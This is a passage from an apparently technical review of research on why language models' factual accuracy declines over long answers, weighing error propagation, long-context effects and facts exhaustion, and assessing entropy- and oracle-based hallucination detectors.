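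Image captions have a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 wrote 1,500 captions. Of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim, 4% weren't in the picture, compared with 7% for the second claim, 10% for the third and 18% from the fourth onwards. But the captions averaged only 3.3 claims, so many had no fourth claim, and the 18% comes only from the longer captions, which could have had more errors throughout. Any average by position has this weakness if the answers differ in length.

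### Five questions in one answer

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) avoided the problem by fixing the number of facts. They asked 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, both one at a time and together in a single prompt. When the questions shared a prompt, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first to 30.1% on the fifth, or about 5 percentage points per question.

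Some of this fall probably comes from differences in how hard the questions were. A model answering the first of five questions hasn't written any answers yet, so it should do about as well as on a question asked alone. But most of the models got only 30% to 50% of the questions right when asked each one alone, which suggests that the first question was easier than average. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from the Wikipedia articles, and it may well have started with the most prominent fact. Accuracy on the questions asked alone, grouped by their place in the list, would show how much of the fall comes from difficulty.

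Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in streaks. An answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum, in which right answers lead to more right answers and errors lead to more errors.

There is a duller explanation, which is that some topics are easier than others. Half of their topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least-viewed. Imagine that a model answers 60% of questions correctly on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and that no answer has any effect on the next. A run of right answers is then a sign that the topic is easy, so the next answer is likely to be right as well. The resulting figures are close to the real ones:

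| Preceding answers | Islam and colleagues | Two kinds of topic, no momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

The toy calculation means that streaks alone are no evidence of momentum, though it ignores the decline with position and doesn't prove that momentum is absent. Testing whether one wrong answer causes the next requires changing the earlier answer while keeping the topic the same.

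### Where the pattern fails

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in hallucination towards the end of answers containing several claims. The result covers answers of up to about 12 claims, as there were too few longer ones to analyse reliably. The answers' shortness does not obviously explain this, because the captions and the five-question answers got worse within a handful of items. The study also removed about a fifth of the claims as too vague to check, such as "He rose to international fame", which may have changed the pattern.

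*Lost in Stories* (2026) recorded where long generated stories contradicted something established earlier, and most contradictions fell between 40% and 60% of the way through. Few can occur at the beginning, when there is hardly anything to contradict. But if models simply got worse the longer they wrote, the last part should have had the most contradictions.

Accuracy can also decline when the model hasn't written the preceding text. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), models filled in missing events in timelines, and their accuracy was 45% near the beginning of a timeline, 38% in the middle and 34% near the end, probably because the later events were harder to know or guess. A chronological biography also puts such events last, so its accuracy could fall in the same way with no change in the model's internal state.

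## Experiments on why later text is less accurate

Researchers have proposed three reasons why accuracy falls along a long answer. Early errors could lead to later ones (error propagation). The growing amount of text could make the model less accurate, whatever the text contains (long context). Or the model could use up the facts it knows well and move on to ones it knows badly (facts exhaustion). Because all three can produce the same decline, researchers have to change one factor (the earlier errors, the length of the text or the supply of facts) while holding the other two constant.

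In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, James Xu Zhao and colleagues tested all three on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split each one into atomic facts, and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

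These drops are small, and the automatic checker disagreed with human judges on about 11% of facts. If the checker was equally unreliable at every answer length, its errors couldn't have created a trend. But if it tended to reject true facts that are hard to look up, and such facts are more common in longer answers, the real decline is even smaller than the measured one.

The figures also show roughly where accuracy falls. If a 200-word biography were the 100-word one with another 100 words added, the added words would have to be 89.9% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%. By the same reasoning, the 300 words between 200 and 500 would be 89.4% accurate. This is only an approximation, because GPT-4o writes a new text each time, but accuracy seems to drop after the opening and then stay nearly level rather than decline steadily.

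### One false fact and the next

To look for propagation, Zhao and colleagues wrote each biography as a string of ones and zeros, with x_t = 1 if fact t is false, and measured how well the string predicts itself k facts later:

r_k = Σ_t (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ_t (x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the share of false facts in that biography. Subtracting it keeps differences between easy and hard subjects from looking like momentum, as they did in the five-question test's streaks. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts two to eight positions apart.

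When 9% of facts are false, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring facts means that the next fact is false about 18% of the time after a false one and 8% of the time after a true one, so the risk roughly doubles for that one fact. For small Qwen3 models, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the risk rises by a factor of 1.08 to 1.71 in answers that mix true and false claims. Some of the increase probably comes from a shared mistake rather than from one false fact leading to another. Neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence, and one wrong film title can make both "he starred in it" and "it came out in 1994" false.

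The zero correlations at greater distances are more informative about drift. If a biography of 60 facts had no errors in the first half and 18% errors in the second, the correlation between errors would be about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and still about 0.06 for facts eight apart. GPT-4o's biographies did not show this pattern, so a lasting rise of that size can't have been typical. A smaller rise could have gone unnoticed, since going from 6% errors to 12% would produce a correlation of only about 0.01.

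### A false first sentence

Correlations can't establish causes, so the next test changed the text. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each biography, made it false, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth moves from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They compared the results with continuations of the original sentence:

| First sentence | Accuracy of first sentence | Accuracy of second sentence | Accuracy of everything after the first |
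|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

Accuracy fell by half a point in the second sentence and rose very slightly in the rest of the biography. The continuations from a false sentence averaged 58.6 facts instead of 60.4, which may explain the tiny gain.

A language model computes its hidden states from the tokens in its context, so the same false date in the same place produces the same hidden states whether a researcher planted it or the model wrote it. However, planted errors can differ in kind from the model's own. A birth date that is a year out hardly affects anything else in a life story, while the false claim that Matthew Perry studied at the University of Southern California can lead to further claims about his time there. The edit was also mild, as 83% of the facts in the falsified sentences were still true. The test is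 good evidence that a wrong date has little effect on GPT-4o's later accuracy, but weaker evidence about the effect of a wrong college.

### More text before the same topic

To test the long-context explanation, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They scored only the career section. Its accuracy went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section got longer, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section got longer.

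The career experiment also tests whether earlier errors cause later ones. In one respect it is a better test than inserting a falsified sentence, because the errors were the model's own. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life or personal life in a separate experiment, about one fact in six was false. The longer opening sections in the career experiment presumably contained errors at a similar rate, yet the career sections that followed were no less accurate. Any hallucinatory state the model entered while writing the opening section therefore did not persist into the next one.

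However, 500 words is not a long context for a modern model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put thousands of blank spaces between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. With 7,500 to 30,000 of these filler tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 to 8.5 points on school maths problems but only 0.3 to 2.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Claude 3.5 lost about 42 points on MMLU with the smallest amount of filler, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Length alone can therefore reduce accuracy, but the filler in these tests was more than ten times as long as the biographies.

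Another gap in the career test is that every career section followed an opening section of at least 100 words. If all the harm from length occurred within the first 100 words, the test would have missed it.

### Two topics in the same space

The last test varied how much GPT-4o wrote about each topic. The model either wrote 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's early life, or split the 400 words between two topics. Zhao and colleagues pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same number of words. Accuracy was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when the model split the text between two topics. For early life and career, it rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. They conclude that the decline is mainly due to facts exhaustion, meaning that the model runs short of facts about a topic.

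That reading is reasonable, but the two-topic test doesn't prove it. A drift toward hallucination that started over at each heading would give the same result, because two short drifts would produce fewer errors than one long one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states or the set of facts it knows, so they could not check whether the facts late in the text were ones it didn't know.

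One of the paper's examples suggests that GPT-4o sometimes got facts wrong in longer answers even though it had learned them. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it correctly wrote that he was Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly wrote that he was elevated to the post in 2009.

### Errors about facts the model knows

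The five-question test contains many cases like Kakru's date. For about a quarter of the facts, Islam and colleagues found that a model gave one right answer and one wrong one. In most of these cases, the model was right when it answered the question alone and wrong when it answered all five together. The question fixed which facts the answer needed, so the model was not moving on to more obscure ones. A strict version of exhaustion, in which the model goes wrong only where it has nothing to recall, can't explain these errors. A looser version might, because a fact that the model can only just recall could be the first it gets wrong when it has several things to do at once.

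In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can judge its own claims. They turned each claim in a biography into a question, showed the model its answer, and asked whether the answer was right, with "none of the above" as an extra option. With that option added, ChatGPT stopped judging many of its true claims to be right, especially those from late in the text. Its confidence was apparently lower for later facts even when they were correct, as exhaustion predicts.

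The results for newer models were less clear. Some made more unsupported claims towards the end even though their judgements of their own claims hardly changed with position. Retrieved documents raised accuracy but didn't remove the late decline. Tu and colleagues suggest that both error propagation and dwindling knowledge contribute to the decline.

### Snowballing

An early mistake can also lead a model to make false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step: whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state ever attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. They were usually wrong, and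 they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685.

In a new session, the researchers asked about each false justification, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The right answer to these checks was always "no", so a habit of answering "no" would inflate the figures. But on the senator and flight questions, the models had originally answered "yes" by mistake, so such a habit can't fully explain the results.

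Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make further ones consistent with it. Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, it backed up an earlier error with a claim it could recognise as false.

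Snowballing is the clearest case of an early error causing later ones, and it is not gradual. The model commits to a wrong answer in a single token, and the text that follows justifies that answer. This depends on an unusual kind of question, where the answer comes before the reasons. Models that reason before answering probably snowball less often than the models available in 2023.

### Editing a DNA sequence

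The main evidence against exhaustion as a general explanation comes from SALT, Amit and colleagues' benchmark of long tasks with exact answers. For their experiment on earlier errors, they used the DNA task, in which a model can't run out of facts. Changing one letter of the output also doesn't change the correct answer for any other letter.

They took a model's own output, picked a target letter, and edited the letters before it, replacing correct ones with random wrong ones or wrong ones with correct ones. They then had the model write the target letter again. Each edited version had an unedited counterpart with the same model, sequence and target, which gave about 51,000 cases for comparison.

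In this experiment, earlier errors made later errors more likely. With the recent letters held constant, making another 10% of the earlier letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct target letter by nearly 4 percentage points (a slope of 0.37). The slope for the last ten letters alone was 0.19, about half as large. On average, corrupting the sequence lowered the chance of a correct letter by 21 points, while repairing the sequence raised the chance by 8. Akarlar's activation swaps showed a similar imbalance.

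A recent error lowers accuracy more than three times as much as a distant one. Halfway through a typical sequence, there are about 50 earlier letters, so one extra error among them raises the overall share of errors by 2 points and lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points. If the error is among the last ten letters, it also raises the recent share by 10 points, and accuracy falls by about 2.6 points in total. Distant errors have a larger combined effect only because there can be so many of them.

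Output length had its own effect on accuracy. After adjusting for earlier errors, Amit and colleagues estimate that the chance of a correct letter falls by 43 percentage points as the output grows, with 95% of the fall in the first 67 letters. They describe this as a limited burden compared with the effect of earlier errors, but it is still large. Even when every earlier letter is correct, their fitted curve falls from 92% at the start to no more than 23% at the longest outputs, about what a model would get by guessing among four letters.

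The experiments did not vary length independently, so they show only an association. It may come partly from skipped letters, a problem specific to copying tasks. Random wrong letters could make it harder for a model to keep its place, so skipped letters may also explain part of the apparent propagation of errors.

Across the benchmark, the average gap between the probability a model gave its output and its accuracy grew from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy was falling, so the models were almost certainly becoming more overconfident. Confidence also ranked single items within an answer only weakly, and together these results are some evidence against any version of drift in which confidence falls first. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms but made the ranking worse, cutting the AUROC of the confidence scores by 23%.

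### A running total

DNA copying is an unusual task, but another experiment in which the model has all the facts it needs supports the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so a total carried over from an earlier mistake did not itself count as a new error.

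The more errors there were in the history, the less accurate the model became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training models to produce likely continuations, which leads a model to continue the pattern when its history is full of mistakes. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, which is the long-context effect. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the long-context effect nearly disappeared, but self-conditioning remained.

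Reasoning before each answer kept earlier errors from making Qwen3 models less accurate. At turn 100, these models were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided making more errors by ignoring those answers.

Reasoning models can also recover from errors in their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open-weight models partway through solving problems and inserted a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact. The models continued from each edit eight times. In most settings, they still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts for nearly all the problems. Larger models recovered better, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

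Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without such phrases, even though the content was the same. Recovery also made the reasoning longer, and some edits more than tripled its length. Every model could solve all the problems without interference, so the results may be worse where the model is already unsure.

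### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could facts run out? | Change to earlier text | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, biographies | Yes | One false sentence | No clear change |
| Amit and colleagues, DNA | No | Few or many wrong letters | Fell with the share of errors |
| Sinha and colleagues, running total | No | Chosen share of wrong answers | Fell, except in thinking models |
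| von Recum and colleagues, reasoning | Hardly | One faulty step | Mostly recovered |

The size of the edit accounts for some of the disagreement. By the fortieth fact, a single false sentence at the start of a biography has almost no effect on the share of errors so far. Even if biographies behaved like DNA sequences, accuracy over the whole text would fall by only about a point on average, too little for a test on 183 people to detect reliably.

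But only the false sentence comes before the second sentence. The false sentence was 14 points less accurate than the original. At the slopes from the DNA task, the second sentence's accuracy should have fallen by about 8 points, but it fell by half a point. So errors do seem to propagate less in biographies than in the DNA task.

The likely reason is that the facts in a biography are mostly separate. Harrison Ford's birthday has no bearing on which films he made, and GPT-4o can recall each from its training without the other. In the DNA task and the running total, the earlier answers show the model what sort of output to produce, so earlier errors serve as examples of wrong output. In Zhang's yes-or-no questions, the later claims depend even more on the first, since they exist only to support it. Within SALT, the association between past and future errors also varied by task, and was weaker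 when models predicted a program's output and stronger for one type of matrix product.

The DNA and career results on length may be compatible. The effect in the DNA task was nearly complete after 67 letters, while the career test began at 100 words, so both results would follow if accuracy drops early and then levels off. The biography scores at different lengths suggest roughly the same pattern, but an easy first sentence is enough to explain the early drop in biographies.

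GPT-4o is a single system that was strong for its time, and nobody has run the falsified-sentence test on the small open models that most activation studies use. Llama 2's biographies contained far more false facts than GPT-4o's, so an early error in them would usually have been one of many. Propagation could matter more in those texts, and the GPT-4o result does not rule that out.

Exhaustion is therefore the best-supported explanation for why accuracy falls in biographies written by a capable model, although some late errors concern facts the model can recall. It can't be the general explanation, because accuracy also falls in tasks that require no facts.

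### What each cause would mean for drift

Under facts exhaustion, the model has to supply harder facts as the answer goes on. The fiftieth fact about a minor judge is harder to write than the first, and it would have been just as hard if the user had asked for it at the outset. The model's hidden states would differ between the two facts, as they do between any easy and hard question, but writing the earlier facts would not have moved them from one region to another. A monitor could still use the difference to catch errors. The remedy would be to end the answer sooner or give the model more facts, since steering the activations could not supply a fact the model never learned.

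Propagation fits the idea of drift much better. The model answers the same request worse because of what is already in the text, so its state has changed in a meaningful sense. The change can be gradual, as in the running-total experiment, where accuracy fell steadily as the share of earlier errors rose, or come from one token, as in snowballing. Correcting the text early should help, although the DNA results suggest that this restores only part of the lost accuracy.

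A long-context effect would change the state too, but without any errors to set it off. Clean text would not prevent it.

A probe's score could rise over the course of a biography because the model is drifting or because the facts are getting harder, and the curve would look the same. To tell these apart, researchers need to hold the fact constant and change what comes before it. For example, they could rotate the order of five fixed questions so that each one comes last once, then compare the hidden states for the same question in first and last place.

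## Confidence before and after the first false token

Under the drift hypothesis, confidence falls as an answer goes wrong. This is fairly easy to check with token entropy, which anyone who can run a model can compute at every token. Entropy might climb over many tokens before the first false claim, which would support the hypothesis and could give a useful warning. It might jump only at the first false token. Or it might stay low throughout, and a monitor based on confidence would miss the error.

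### The general trend

Models normally become more confident as they generate text, so a slow loss of confidence would reverse the usual trend. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy, so a value of 5 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. In most of their tests on Llama models, the branching factor fell smoothly as the output grew longer.

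Chat models were already confident at the start. Their branching factor at the first positions could be as low as 1.2, compared with 12 for the same model before chat training. Yang and colleagues replaced what the model had already written with different text and found that the decline in branching factor was largely a general effect of a model conditioning on its own output. Unexpected text raised the branching factor again for a while.

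They did not check whether the outputs were true, and a falling average could hide a brief loss of confidence before a false claim. But the long tasks in SALT gave a similar result, with models becoming more overconfident as accuracy fell. Confidence evidently does not normally fall steadily over a long answer.

### A spike at the onset

The most detailed measurements around the onset come from *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Its author, Kushal Chakrabarti, had Qwen3 models answer prompts on 401 topics from a collection called LongFact++. Claude, with web search, then split each answer into claims and labelled them as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti lined the answers up at the first token of the first unsupported claim and averaged the entropy, in nats:

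| Model | Five tokens before | Onset | Level afterwards | Half-life of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 0.6 tokens |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.9 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.7 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 tokens |

Average entropy more than doubled at the first false token in all four models, then lost half of that rise within one token. An average can jump this sharply only if entropy spiked suddenly in at least some of the answers. The five-token baseline can't rule out a slow rise over the hundred tokens before it, though the falling branching factor makes that unlikely as a general pattern.

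I would worry more about what the spike is a spike in.

The onset of a hallucination is always the start of a claim, while the tokens before it usually belong to the end of another claim. At the start of any claim, true or false, the model has to choose what to say next. When the Matthew Perry biography moves from his parents to his education, entropy should rise whether or not it names the right college. A fair comparison would therefore be between the onset and the first tokens of true claims. Without it, some of the spike in entropy may only reflect a change of subject.

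A spike this brief would also barely change the sentence averages that Spataru and colleagues compared with accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, entropy at the onset was 0.82 above the baseline, which would add only about 0.03 to the average for a 25-token sentence.

The jump in entropy from 1.18 to 1.66 in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* is weaker independent confirmation than it seems. Igor Itkin, the paper's author, did not have the entropy of the models that wrote the answers, and used a small outside model, TinyLlama, to read the finished text instead. The figures therefore measure how predictable the text was to another model. TinyLlama's entropy also depended on writing style. The gap between hallucinated and sound answers to the same query averaged 0.295 when different models had written them, but only 0.09 when the same model had written both.

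Itkin's trained detector already scores 0.45 before the first false token, but the network reads the text in both directions, so that score takes later tokens into account and is not a forecast. A version that read only backwards, and so had already read the false span, averaged 0.49 just before the onset. The version that read only forwards, the only one that could run while a model is writing, averaged 0.42 before the onset and 0.57 inside the span.

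### The first false token and the ones after it

If entropy spikes and then recovers within a token, it should identify the first token of a hallucination well and the rest poorly. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports this pattern. Snel and Oh recomputed each model's own probabilities for every token in the RAGTruth answers written by three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the span was only slightly above 0.5.

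This also explains a poor result in Itkin's paper, where entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.551 across all hallucinated tokens. The spans in RAGTruth average 9.4 tokens, so only about one hallucinated token in nine is the first in its span. The AUROC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. With 0.8 for first tokens and, say, 0.52 for the others, the average is 0.55. Itkin attributes the poor result to the use of an outside model, but the entropy of the model that wrote the text would probably have done little better.

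An AUROC of 0.8 is also less useful than it sounds, because first hallucinated tokens are so rare. Itkin found that only about 0.6% of supported tokens in RAGTruth are directly followed by the start of a hallucination. If the entropies of first hallucinated tokens and ordinary tokens follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 70% of the first tokens also flags about 25% of the ordinary ones, so only about one flagged token in 60 would begin a hallucination. Snel and Oh also found that detection of first tokens varied a lot between answers.

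Short answers are an easier case. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions and computed the entropy of the first meaningful token of each answer. This entropy predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and checking how far they agreed in meaning gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much compute. The first token of a short answer is usually where the model picks a name. A long answer contains many such choices, and their positions aren't known in advance. Gabriel and Wang caution that the method may not carry over to long text.

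A shortage of facts would produce this pattern. When a model has no record of where someone studied, several colleges are plausible and the probability spreads across them. Once it has written "University of Southern", the next word is nearly certain, whether or not the person ever went there. An unlucky draw or a critical window would also fit the pattern. The tipping theory predicts the peak too, but it also predicts that entropy rises on the way to the boundary. The hallucination basin theory fits less well because, on a literal reading, it predicts that entropy stays high after the onset, whereas most of the rise disappears at once.

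### Comparing the model with a stronger one

Low entropy after the onset doesn't mean that the model is back on course. To measure how far off it is, Chakrabarti compares it with an "oracle", which is a larger model reading the same text. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the model M and the oracle O is

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

This is positive when the model gives the token more probability than the oracle does. Now average δ over all the tokens, weighting each by the model's own probability. The result is the KL divergence of the model from the oracle:

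E[δ] = Σ_x p_M(x) δ(x) = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to δ and rearranged, this gives

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the KL divergence the bias and the variance the risk. Bias is the average disagreement, while risk is how much the disagreement differs from one candidate token to another. Three invented cases with two candidate tokens show how they come apart:

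| Case | Model | Oracle | Entropy | Bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| Small chance of a blunder | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.93 |

In the last case, the model looks safe on two of the three measures. It is confident (low entropy), and its most likely token matches the oracle's (low bias). But it has a 2% chance of producing output to which the oracle assigns almost no probability (high risk). Chakrabarti calls this combination "precarious".

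The paper also argues that a model's own probabilities give no information about risk, whereas entropy is at least part of the bias, since the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy. The claim about risk is too strong, because the variance of δ can be expanded in the same way, and one of its terms, the variance of ln p_M, depends only on the model. Computing the full risk requires an oracle, as does computing the full bias.

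With Qwen3-14B as the oracle, bias and risk jumped at the onset, as entropy did, but took longer than entropy to subside. The half-life was 2.5 to 3.1 tokens for bias and 3.4 to 4.6 tokens for risk (measured as a standard deviation). When the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from another developer, both half-lives were mostly between one and three tokens, although matching the two vocabularies added noise.

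These times are still short. With a half-life of 4.4 tokens, about four-fifths of the rise is gone after ten tokens, or roughly one phrase. The final levels don't show a persistent hidden risk either. Risk settled no more than 9% above its level before the onset. Entropy fell faster at first but settled 11% to 45% above its earlier level, depending on the model. Entropy's higher final level is some evidence of a small, lasting loss of confidence after the first false claim, though harder facts later in the answer could also cause it.

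An oracle is another language model and can make the same mistakes as the smaller one. A statistical model fitted to δ alone separated tokens in false claims from tokens in true ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, so δ is useful but far from a direct measure of truth.

### When one false claim follows another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* proposes that risk turns into bias when the model draws a bad token, which then stays in the context and makes the next false claim likelier. The evidence begins with how often a claim is false after a true claim and after a false one. These are the rates in answers that contain both kinds:

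| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

In each of the three larger models, the risk of error is 20 or 21 points higher after a false claim than after a true one. This suggests that mistakes do not compound more strongly in larger models, although Chakrabarti concludes from the ratios that they do. The ratio keeps rising because the larger models make fewer errors after true claims, so nearly the same difference is a bigger multiple.

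These rates also do not establish that one false claim causes the next. Leaving out the answers that are entirely true or entirely false removes some of the effect of topic difficulty, but it keeps both answers with one false claim in ten and answers with nine in ten. Difficult topics would still produce runs of errors, as they could in the five-question test.

In a smaller run on 32 prompts, the ratio was still between 1.43 and 2.14 in five models with greedy decoding, which rules out unlucky draws. Greedy decoding still commits the model to a particular token, so the wrong text could still do harm, but evidently this doesn't require random sampling.

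Chakrabarti also finds that the tokens between two false claims are more often in the precarious state than those between a false claim and a true one. The shares were 40% and 23% for Qwen3-14B, and 44% and 38% for the 8B model. For the 1.7B model, the share was slightly higher between a false claim and a true one. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 pairs of claims. An experiment that reduced the risk during generation provides stronger evidence for a causal role.

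### Semantic entropy on follow-on errors

Token entropy can be high just because there are many ways to word the same fact. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The model answers the same prompt several times, a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers agree, the score is zero.

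Chakrabarti scored single claims by generating 25 answers to each prompt and having a language-inference model group them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Semantic entropy across these three groups averaged 0.255 to 0.365 on the first false claim of a run and 0.167 to 0.264 on the false claims directly after it, a drop of 28% to 34%. A score of 0.17 results when 24 of the 25 answers fall into one group and one falls into another.

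The paper takes these low scores as a sign that models become confident in the later errors, so that detectors miss them. The scores may also be low because the 25 answers start again from the prompt, and most of them won't contain the original false claim. Suppose a biography says that Perry studied at the University of Southern California and then names a teacher he had there. The other biographies would probably not mention the teacher, so they would neither support nor contradict the claim. All 25 would land in the same group, and the semantic entropy would be zero even though none of them agreed with the claim.

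The comparison also covers only false claims. If semantic entropy is lower on later true claims too, a detector based on it may separate later true and false claims as well as it does for earlier ones.

### Do larger models decline faster?

The title of *Reliability Scales Inversely* refers to its broadest claim, that larger models are less reliable over the course of an answer. The measure behind it is the relative rise in the share of false claims from the start of an answer to the end. On LongFact++, the rise was 13.9% for Qwen3-0.6B and 152.8% for Qwen3-32B. Applying each model's rise to its starting rate gives approximate rates for the end (approximate because the two numbers come from different statistical fits):

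| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 points |

Larger models tend to lose more accuracy over the course of an answer than the smallest model, but the decline doesn't grow steadily with size. The percentage-point increase in the error rate peaks at 4 billion parameters and is lower in the two largest models. The slope in log-odds, which doesn't depend on a small starting rate in the same way, is 0.40 in the smallest model, 1.00 at 4B, 0.81 at 14B and 1.14 at 32B. Although the largest model declines more than the smallest, it is still far more accurate at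 the end of an answer than the smallest is at the beginning.

Larger models are more accurate overall, but biographies are a partial exception. In the biography test, 65.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims were supported, compared with 67.2% for Qwen3-14B, and the larger model had a steeper decline. The test included only 64 people, so that difference could easily be chance.

A simple explanation for the pattern is that the models have learned too few facts. The smallest model gets most claims wrong from the start, so its accuracy can't fall much. A larger model gets the prominent facts right, and these usually come first, but it makes more errors when it reaches the obscure ones.

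None of this shows whether individual answers decline gradually. The fitted model is

ln [P(true) / P(false)] = β₀ + β₁ · position + u

where position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and u allows some answers to be more accurate than others throughout. The curve has a single slope and is smooth by construction, however abruptly the individual answers change.

### Errors without a loss of confidence

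Models make some errors with no loss of confidence, including a few about facts they can recall. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters thousands of trivia questions, asking each question six times. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right every time, then asked the question again with a different introduction. Under realistic prompts, the models got 4% to 11% of the known answers wrong. Even a request for accuracy could have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

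The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to known questions still counted as confident. These errors are fairly rare, at 0.3% to 5% of all known questions, but a monitor that detects only drops in confidence would miss them all.

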